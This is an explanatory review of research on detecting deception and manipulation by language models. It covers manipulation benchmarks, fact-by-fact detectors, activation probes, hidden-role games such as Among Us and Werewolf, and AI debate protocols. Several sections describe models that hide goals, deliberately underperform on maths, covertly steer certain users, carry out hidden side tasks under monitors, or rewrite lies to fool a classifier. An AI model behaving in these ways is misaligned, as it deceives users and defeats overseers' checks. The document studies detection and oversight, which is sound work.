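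Researchers can avoid such disagreements by producing the manipulation themselves, but it is then only as subtle as they make it. Srivastav and colleagues took this approach for their ten kinds of hidden influence. They set up small models to covertly promote an agenda in their answers on certain topics and to answer normally on others, so they knew in advance which answers were manipulative.

### Newer models and manipulative dialogue

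GPT-5 Chat scored 70.9% on ReaMent, hardly better than it would have scored by calling every dialogue manipulative. It flagged 94.5% of the manipulative dialogues but, judging from its published scores, also about 85% of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 62.7% but was slightly better at telling the two kinds apart. It flagged 71% of the manipulative dialogues and about 57% of the rest.

An older benchmark of film dialogues allows a rough comparison across generations of models. *MentalManip* (2024) introduced the benchmark and tested GPT-4 Turbo on it. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 Chat. All four models judged the dialogues without seeing any examples first.

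| Detector | Accuracy on film dialogues |
|---|---|
| Always answering "manipulative" | About 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% |

The studies used somewhat different prompts and test dialogues, so small differences between their results mean little, but a large improvement would have been visible. Better prompting improved results more than switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Chat did. GPT-4o reached 77.8% when its prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

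The labels may be part of the problem, since a model can apply a reasonable standard and still be marked wrong if people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Small models did much better after Gao and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's labels, along with extra dialogues and explanations by a larger model. One of them, Phi-3.5 Mini, reached 81.2% on ReaMent, catching 83% of the manipulative dialogues and flagging 23% of the others. But it may partly have learned these annotators' standard for manipulation.

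*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on real scams, specially trained models handled unfamiliar scams less well than general-purpose language models did. Larger language models generally beat smaller ones, though good prompts narrowed the gap. Size may help more with scams because a message usually either is or isn't a scam.

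Srivastav and colleagues' test also has definite answers, and it allows a cleaner comparison of two generations of models. Without a description of what to look for, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of innocent answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, but it missed 27% of manipulative answers, compared with 20%. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't help, partly because a combined score called F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.75. But F1 doesn't count innocent answers that are correctly left unflagged. The average of the two error rates barely changed, from 19.5% to 18.5%, so GPT-5.4 seems mainly to be less likely to flag answers. That is an advantage when manipulation is rare and false alarms outnumber correct detections.

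Reasoning models differed even more in how readily they flagged answers as manipulative. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the non-manipulative ones. Giving o3 a description of the specific tactic cut its misses to 22%, but giving it descriptions of all ten tactics at once cut them only to 33%. Detectors that rely on such descriptions are likely to do worst on tactics that nobody has described yet.

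### Checking one fact at a time

A detector could do better by comparing an answer with the facts the speaker had. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, built a system that does this in three stages:

1. One AI agent breaks the speaker's information into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 (decisive).
2. A second agent checks how the answer treats each fact. It gives four scores from 0 to 1, for leaving the fact out, distorting it, changing the subject to avoid it, and obscuring it with vague language.
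3. The system averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average across all the facts.

Suppose a copywriter knows that similar headphones sell for $80 but advertises a pair as "was $160, now $80". The usual price is a decisive fact with a weight of 3. If the agent scores it 1 for omission, 1 for distortion and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.5. If the only other fact is the product's name, with a weight of 2 and scores of 0, the overall deception score is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.3.

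Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, in scenarios that gave it a reason to mislead. Two experts labelled every answer and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84), probably because they could compare each answer with the facts. The researchers compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DECOR scored 0.935 when run with GPT-4o, while simply asking GPT-4o whether the answer was deceptive scored 0.899. The best rival method scored 0.931, so DECOR's main advantage is that it shows which fact the speaker mishandled.

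The researchers then ran DECOR with 15 models and got scores from 0.875 to 0.974. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.915, lower than GPT-4o's 0.935, though GPT-5.4 scored 0.960. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.974, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.964. The researchers tested plain prompting only with GPT-4o, so these scores don't show how much DECOR helps the other models.

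Performance was much worse on conversations. On 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds, DECOR scored 0.654 and plain prompting scored 0.399, so plain prompting usually ranked honest dialogues as more suspicious than deceptive ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that a single overall judgement misses clues spread over many turns. The sample is small, but the drop is worrying because AI persuades people more in conversation than with a single message.

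DECOR also needs information that the target of a deception usually lacks. In the headphone scenario, the system is given both the normal price and the seller's aim of faking a discount. A shopper with that information wouldn't need a detector. DECOR suits an auditor who can read a chatbot's instructions and source material, but it can't check an answer against facts it hasn't been given.

A persuader can also revise a message before anyone reads it. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model could rewrite deceptive statements so that a classifier classified them as truthful.

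### Trying to persuade a model

Researchers can also test a model by trying to persuade it. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had two models play invented people discussing propagandistic statements, one as a persuader and the other as a sceptical listener. Roy asked the listener for its view repeatedly, both before and after the persuader's argument, and compared the two sets of answers.

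The Jensen-Shannon divergence measured the change by comparing each set of answers with the average of the two. It is 0 if the proportions of the answers don't change and, on the usual scale, 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. If a listener agrees with a statement 20% of the time before the argument and 60% afterwards, the divergence is about 0.12. A fall from 60% to 20% gives the same figure, so a listener that turned against a statement after hearing an argument for it would look as persuadable as one that came to accept it.

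Roy's models included four from the Qwen family, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Persuaders of every size had little effect on the 14-billion-parameter listener. They affected the 7-billion-parameter listener most, so resistance didn't rise steadily with size. Perhaps the smallest models couldn't follow the arguments well enough to be affected by them.

The largest listener model's resistance to the propaganda isn't evidence of discernment, because the model may have ignored every argument regardless of its quality or stuck to its assigned character, rather than noticed the flaws.

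*Cited but Unused* (2026) provides some evidence that some language models can recognise false information. Researchers planted false facts in passages that models used to answer questions. They then looked for answers in which the model gave the planted value but also stated the value it had learned in training and objected that the source seemed wrong. No model below 7 billion parameters gave such an answer. A 7-billion-parameter model did so once, and Qwen2.5 14B did so in about a quarter of its recorded cases. But noticing a wrong fact in a passage is easier than resisting a persuader who answers objections.

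The sharp change between 7 and 14 billion parameters is also a reason not to extend Roy's results to current models. The Qwen models Roy tested were small and already dated in 2025, and behaviour absent in them may be common in models many times larger. How readily a model gives way also depends on its post-training, so a large model trained to please users could give way more readily than a small one.

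### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers. Researchers build a linear probe, the simplest kind, as follows:

1. They collect examples in which a model states something true and others in which it states something false that it has reason to know is false.
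2. They run the examples through the model and record its activations at one layer, often at the last word.
3. They fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for falsehoods and low for honest statements.
4. They choose a threshold, for example one that flags only 1% of ordinary answers.
5. They apply the same weights and threshold to new statements.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 2 and −1, instead of the thousands in a real model. The probe's weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and it subtracts a constant of 1. The sum is (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5. The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) converts this to an estimated 82% chance that the statement is deceptive.

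Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes on models arguing for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The probes' accuracy (not AUROC) was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% on non-reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion, and above 90% on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probes worked best about two-thirds of the way through the models' layers.

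When Boxo and colleagues removed the pattern a probe had found in a model's activations and trained a new probe, the new one often still worked. In some of the larger models, they could repeat this nearly 100 times. Deception therefore seems to produce many patterns in the activations, and a probe that relies on one may miss a lie that produces others. Boxo and colleagues had also explicitly instructed the models to argue for wrong answers, which they acknowledge may not be true deception. A probe could score well by recognising the effect of that instruction, which wouldn't help with a model that misleads unprompted.

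### Lies on instruction and lies from training

In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute compared the two kinds of lie. They first told 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They tried four detectors: two probes, a test based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, and a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. All four tended to do better on more capable models. This is some of the best evidence that detection can improve as models advance, but it covers only lies told on instruction.

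The researchers then trained models to hide a belief. One model learned to assume that every user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On denials like this, one probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and the other's from 0.87 to 0.75. The model that read the speaker's reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

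Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known 2025 probe result. The original study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After they fixed a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

### FIBS

Four months later, probes did much better on some of the same models. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts that were far more varied than a set of true and false trivia answers. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by an honest or a false reply. Others contain lies told under pressure or in deception games. The researchers also tried larger probes, including a small neural network that combines information from several layers and many words.

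In one test, AI agents worked on computer tasks, and some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They compared a probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best text monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

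These seemingly small differences matter more when false alarms have to be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of a large Qwen model's harmful steps than a strong text monitor did. Probes also improved with more training examples, with no sign of levelling off, and did far better on large models than on the smallest ones. On the longer tasks, however, vague questions caused false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, which an overseer may not know to do.

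In the hardest test, probes had to distinguish a false denial of a hidden goal from a true denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues used one model of their own and seven trained by Cooney and colleagues.

| Models denying a hidden goal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Two that assumed the user's gender | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| One that did badly at maths on purpose | 0.63 |

These results are much better than the earlier 0.75, but the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had also flagged, which may have removed difficult cases. They also tested a simpler method, in which they asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC for this method was 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

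The probe may have failed on the maths model because the model did not "believe" it had a hidden goal when the researchers asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. A related problem arose with the researchers' own model, which they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who tested the model as a free user would probably have found nothing wrong.

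Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also look only for statements that a model has reason to think false. If a persuasive chatbot gets a statistic wrong because it learned the wrong figure, there is no lie for the probes to detect. They aren't designed to catch a misleading selection of true facts either.

Finally, a probe needs access to the activations of the model producing the text. A developer has that access and can run a probe during testing or while customers use the model. A voter or shopper who talks to a chatbot through a website sees only its words. Copying the conversation into an open model wouldn't help much, because the open model would produce its own activations and wouldn't have the chatbot's hidden instructions. Users would have to rely on the developer to run the probe and report the results, even when the developer profits from the persuasion.

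## Games in which the same models deceive and detect

Hidden-role games such as Mafia, also called Werewolf, test both how well a model deceives and how well it detects deception. Most tests of detectors measure only detection, because they use deception that researchers prepared in advance. In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them by talking and voting. The rules give the hidden players a reason to deceive without scripting what they say, and the researchers know each player's role. Any model can play either side, so researchers can rate each one separately as a deceiver and as a detector, then check which rating rises faster as models improve.

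The main weakness is that these ratings usually come from wins, and a side can win without deceiving or detecting anyone.

### Hoodwinked

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had OpenAI's models play a murder mystery. The players search a locked house for the key while one of them secretly kills the others. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote to banish someone.

O'Gara compared four models, from a small version of GPT-3 up to GPT-4, as killers against the same opponents. The more advanced killer escaped banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons. More advanced killers murdered about as many people as less advanced ones and were seen doing it about as often, so their advantage probably came from what they said afterwards. The more advanced killer did better in all 16 comparisons of a GPT-3 model with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but in only 2 of the 8 that compared GPT-3 models with each other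 or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

O'Gara concluded that more capable models deceive better, but in the published results they also catch the killer more often. The table gives the average share of games in which players banished the killer.

| Killer | Against GPT-3 models | Against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 models | 44% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 20% | 40% |

Upgrading the killer had about as large an effect as upgrading the opponents. When both sides used newer models, players banished the killer in 40% of games instead of 44%, a difference that chance could explain.

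Part of the detectors' improvement came from basic competence. Witnesses run by one of the GPT-3 models voted for the killer they had just seen only 82% of the time, and 70% after a discussion. GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted for the killer.

### Among Us

In Among Us, crewmates on a spaceship complete tasks while impostors posing as crewmates try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting until time runs out.

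Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of a text version of *Among Us*, using 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models the rules but no examples of how to deceive. Each model had a separate Elo rating for each role, which rose after a win and fell after a loss.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to solve tasks, such as DeepSeek R1, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were no better than those of older or smaller models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted both ratings against the models' release dates and found that newer models tended to be better at deception but not at detection.

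This experiment is one of the few to track both skills across many models, and it gives the clearest sign in any of these games that deception is improving faster than detection. However, the "detection" rating counts every crewmate win, including those from finishing tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a model voted for the right player.

### An embodied version

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found a different pattern in a three-dimensional version of Among Us that they built in Minecraft. The models received images of their surroundings, walked around, and talked in meetings. Twelve models played 1,152 games. In each game, one model controlled all six crewmates, and either the same model or a different one controlled both impostors.

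Models that won more often as impostors also won more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation doesn't show which skill grows faster, since both can rise together at different rates. But in the published results for each pairing, models won between 5% and 82% of their games as crewmates and between 36% and 71% as impostors, so the choice of model mattered more on the crewmates' side.

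Newer models weren't reliably better in either role. GPT-5 won 23% of its games as crewmates, while the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini won 64%. As impostors, the two did about equally well.

A much larger set of Werewolf games also suggests that the two skills go together. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 31,472 games with leading models from early 2026 and estimated how much each model contributed to its team's chances in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their team in every role, and GPT-5 mini hurt its team in all of them. These results are better evidence about detection than the crewmates' wins in Among Us, because Werewolf has no tasks to complete and the villagers can win only by voting out the werewolves.

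### How the results could all hold

In Engels and colleagues' Mafia games, the detectors' ratings rose more steeply, which seems to contradict the flat detection ratings in the text version of Among Us. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Crewmates can win by finishing tasks as well as by voting out the impostors. In a separate set of 192 games with two models, Ahn and colleagues found that 98 of the crewmates' 105 wins came from tasks and only 7 from votes. A model could therefore become a much better detector without winning many more games.

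Ahn and colleagues showed this directly by training a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, to be a better crewmate. They trained one version on everything crewmates did in winning games, and another only on votes that correctly named an impostor. Each version then played 16 games against each of three impostor models. The table shows the average results.

| Crewmate model | Games won | Impostors ejected |
|---|---|---|
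| Before training | 17% | 25% |
| Trained on winning games | 48% | 22% |
| Trained on correct votes | 23% | 33% |

The first kind of training nearly tripled the number of wins without improving detection, while the second improved detection but added few wins. The samples are small, but a rating based on wins would have ranked the worse detector higher.

Wins are also an imperfect measure of deception. In the 192 games, impostors' wins correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). No verbal tactic correlated above 0.21. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found in 1,100 text games of Among Us that deceptive talk rarely improved a team's chances of winning. An impostor's rating may therefore rise because the model plans its movements better, even if it is no more persuasive.

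The make-up of the teams may matter even more. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, the players on a team could be different models. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, replacing one of five crewmates with a model 400 points stronger raises the team by 80 points, while replacing one of two impostors raises it by 200. A model that improved equally at deception and detection would then appear, from its wins, to have improved two and a half times as much at deception. In the Mafia and Minecraft games, an upgrade improved every detector on the team at once, and in both, the choice of model made more difference to the detectors than to the deceivers.

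This effect could shrink but not eliminate the growth in detection ratings. With noisy results, though, a small upward trend could easily look flat. The text version of Among Us is therefore weaker evidence that detection has stalled than it first appears.

The rules and the software around the models also affect who wins. In Ahn and colleagues' games, every player was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, yet changing how the crewmates remembered events and planned their moves cut the impostors' share of wins from 60% to 25%. Because a small change to the set-up can reverse the result, a high win rate for deceivers in one game is poor evidence that models deceive better than they detect.

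The same model can also do well in one game and badly in another. GPT-5 mini hurt its team in every Werewolf role, yet it was the best detective in Costa and Vicente's smaller version of Mafia. That game has a single vote, so a detective who knows who the killer is should say so immediately, and GPT-5 mini did so in 99.8% of games. In full Werewolf, a player who reveals this may be killed that night, so waiting is sometimes better.

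Reasoning for longer doesn't always help a deceiver either. When Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5 mini reason more before acting as an impostor, its share of wins fell from 58% to 21% over 24 games. It kept waiting for a chance to kill unseen while the crewmates finished their tasks. This is one model in one game, but it makes it less likely that models simply become better impostors when trained to reason.

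### Judging single statements

A better test of detection asks players about each statement instead of inferring their skill from who won. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, did this in 100 games of Werewolf with two werewolves and six other players:

1. A player makes a public statement.
2. The speaker privately records whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the truth, changed the subject or made something up.
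3. Every other player privately judges whether the statement was deceptive and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
4. Each player updates a running score for the speaker, which gives 70% of the weight to the new statement and 30% to the speaker's record.

The werewolves won 70 games, the other players won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Players could barely tell deceptive statements from honest ones. Their suspicion scores had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Agarwal and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 52%, though their published counts of right and wrong judgements give 57%. A player who called every statement deceptive would have beaten both figures, because about 72% of the judgements were about statements that the speaker had marked as deceptive.

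That high share suggests a problem with the labels. Ordinary villagers, who had no hidden goal, labeled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%. Villagers apparently counted cautious or incomplete remarks as deception. A player who trusted an honest villager's hedged remark could therefore be scored as having missed a deception.

The results also conflict on which kinds of deception are hardest to notice. Agarwal and colleagues write that omissions often escape attention while inventions get caught, but in their table, players flagged omissions more often (57.5%) than inventions (40.1%). Players also flagged 51.4% of statements that the speaker had marked as truthful.

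*WOLF* is therefore more useful as a method than as a measurement. Researchers could improve it by checking statements against the facts of the game instead of asking the speakers. If they then ran the same games with weaker and stronger models, they could measure improvement in detection without relying on wins.

### Comparing models with human players

Games between models don't show whether a model is harder to catch than a person. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people online. Most games had about ten players, two of them mafia. Kao and colleagues removed players' roles from the transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia players. It read each game up to the end of the first day, then the second, and so on.

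| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafia player | 52% | 59% |
| Expected from guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Detector named both | 8% | 13% |
| Expected from guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this game, but the evidence is thin. The gap between 52% and 59% is small enough to be chance, especially since the detector read the same games several times. GPT-4o's advantage was largest after the first day, when the detector did worse than guessing on the GPT-4o games (31%) and got 46% on the human ones. By the fourth day the detector did better on the GPT-4o games (78%) than on the human ones (62.5%), though only 17 games lasted that long.

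The two sets of transcripts also differed greatly in length. A typical GPT-4o message had 110 words and a typical human message had six. The GPT-4o games also had more messages, so they contained nearly 70 times as much text. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length confused the detector, because its accuracy improved as it read more days of a game. But later days also made the task easier, because the mafia kill someone every night and the detector could rule out each victim. With ten players and two victims, guessing at random among the remaining eight would find at least one mafia player 46% of the time, up from 38% among all ten.

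Experienced players might also have been harder to catch than the human players in this study, who were paid online workers typing a few words at a time. The deceiver and the detector were both older OpenAI models, so GPT-4o's way of talking may not have stood out to the detector. A stronger test would match the length of the messages in the two sets of games, then have people and several models judge both sets.

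### Reading activations instead of words

Players in these games can judge one another only by their words and actions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested defenders with more access, by running probes on the internal activations of one player, the open model Phi-4. They trained a probe on contrasting examples from outside the game and had GPT-4o mini label each of the players' actions for lying and deception. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

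That is far better than the 0.55 to 0.58 that players achieved from text in *WOLF*. The size of the gap is uncertain because the games, models and labels all differed, but the gap suggests that a developer who can read a model's activations has a large advantage over the people or models talking to it.

However, the probe may have scored well by detecting the impostor role rather than lies. The label for deception matched that role very closely, and the model's prompt stated which role it had. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons like this. They also found that the probes sometimes reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

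The probes failed on correct and incorrect answers to general questions, with no instruction to be dishonest. When given the start of a wrong answer, Phi-4 often steered back towards the truth. The researchers suggest the probes found no deception because the model wasn't trying to deceive.

Detecting deception was also easier than stopping it. In another model, Llama 3.3 70B, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found a pattern associated with promoting honesty that separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. When they adjusted patterns of this kind to make impostors more honest, small adjustments didn't change the impostors' behavior and large ones made them produce nonsense.

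## Experiments with AI debaters and a judge

A debater can win only by convincing the judge, whereas a player in a hidden-role game can also win by moving well. Unlike the voters and shoppers in earlier experiments, the judge also hears a second speaker, as skilled as the first, who gains by exposing the first one's errors.

### The bet on honesty

Irving and colleagues conjectured that when two debaters are equally persuasive, the honest one has an advantage, because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures that advantage by giving each model two Elo ratings, E_R for arguing the right answer and E_W for arguing the wrong one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the gap between its two ratings predicts how often the judge picks the right answer.

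Suppose a model's E_R is 100 points above its E_W, so the judge is right 64% of the time. If the next version gains 200 points on both sides, the judge's accuracy stays the same. If it gains 200 points when arguing the right answer and 100 when arguing the wrong one, accuracy rises to 76%. If those gains are reversed, accuracy falls to 50%.

True claims seem to have much less of an advantage when only one side speaks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued as persuasively for false claims as for true ones when the listener was unsure. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence offered little protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human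 ones.

Irving and colleagues first tested their hypothesis with images instead of words. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, couldn't see. One program claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels. When the judge saw six random pixels without a debate, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With the debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone and between two in the debate. The narrower choice made the judge's task easier, but the other program could make it harder by picking whichever false digit worked best.

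Two details of this small experiment come up again in debates with words. First, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. Second, the successful lies clustered on eights and nines. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't refute a false claim of an eight by showing a blank spot where an eight would have a stroke.

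### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a more general way for a dishonest debater to win, which they had seen in debates between people. The dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate obfuscation with an example from factoring. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but no published method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Both debaters know that she is wrong about one range, but neither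 can tell which. If Bob challenges a range at random, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the one that contains the factor. Alice then splits that range into ten more, and his chance falls to one in a hundred. Eventually the judge checks a single number, finds that it isn't a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

In Irving and colleagues' example of counting the primes below a million, Bob could win because he could count each half himself. Here, he knows Alice is wrong but can't say where. A reviewer may be in the same position with a long proof or a large program that gives an impossible result.

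Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can settle directly.
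5. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she didn't.

In the factoring example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false but he has no idea which. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. Alice has to show that one of these figures is wrong. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so she gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't beat on average, and that he needs only somewhat more computation than she does.

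However, an honest Alice can also lose, because Bob can attack a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its steps. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that can withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, so a 5% chance of being wrong about each study leaves at most a 20% chance of being wrong about the majority. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is far more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

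An honest prover needs only one stable way to argue for a claim, but some true claims may not have one. The protocol rejects those claims, which is a safer mistake than accepting an argument with a hidden flaw. The result is a theorem about ideal players, and it assumes that the judge answers the last, simplest question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

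### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Most experiments test ordinary debate. Early studies found no significant benefit from debates with one or two turns, in which people argued about a long story that the judge didn't have enough time to read. Khan and colleagues got much better results in 2024 with language models as debaters. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and the judge, who hadn't, chose between two answers to a hard question about it.

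| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without telling them which answers were right. Each debater drafted up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because E_R rose faster than E_W. When the researchers made a lone consultant more persuasive in the same way, the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so a consultant had more room to improve when it was wrong.

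This is the best evidence for the bet, because the same increase in persuasiveness helped the judge when two sides argued and hurt when only one did. But the conditions were favourable, since software marked every quotation that matched the story and judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Neither side could fake the verified quotations, just as neither could fake the pixels in the digit game.

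The experiment also capped the total length of the arguments at 900 words, whether there were two debaters or one consultant, so neither debater could overwhelm the other with claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, length seems to have been AI's main advantage over expert human persuaders.

When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the honest debater had most often made a weak case, usually because it quoted the wrong passages. More skilled debaters might therefore have helped judges even more. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference.

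### Debates without hidden evidence

A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story just by quoting the right sentence. An AI that is more capable than its overseer may instead reason better from the same facts. Kenton and colleagues tested something closer to this by including questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, for which debaters and judge saw the same material, as well as questions about texts hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

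Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On questions without a hidden text, the results were mixed when compared with judges answering alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse. It was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it little new information.

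Every debater was still more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. But on these questions, this advantage didn't clearly grow as debaters became more skilled. Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate may therefore depend on debaters having evidence to reveal.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use AI. Its choice was right for 84% to 88% of the text questions. Judges who heard only a consultant believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent rejected many more of the wrong answers, but they rejected more of the right ones too. Overall accuracy was no higher with debate, and it was lower on questions about hidden texts.

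Suppose an AI answers 85 out of 100 questions correctly. If debate leads the judge to reject 5 more of the 15 wrong answers and 6 more of the 85 right ones, the judge's accuracy falls by one percentage point. That is slightly worse for someone who just wants answers, but it may still be worthwhile for an overseer trying to catch a model's mistakes.

### People with beliefs of their own

Real audiences often have an opinion before the argument starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources in every role.

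| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

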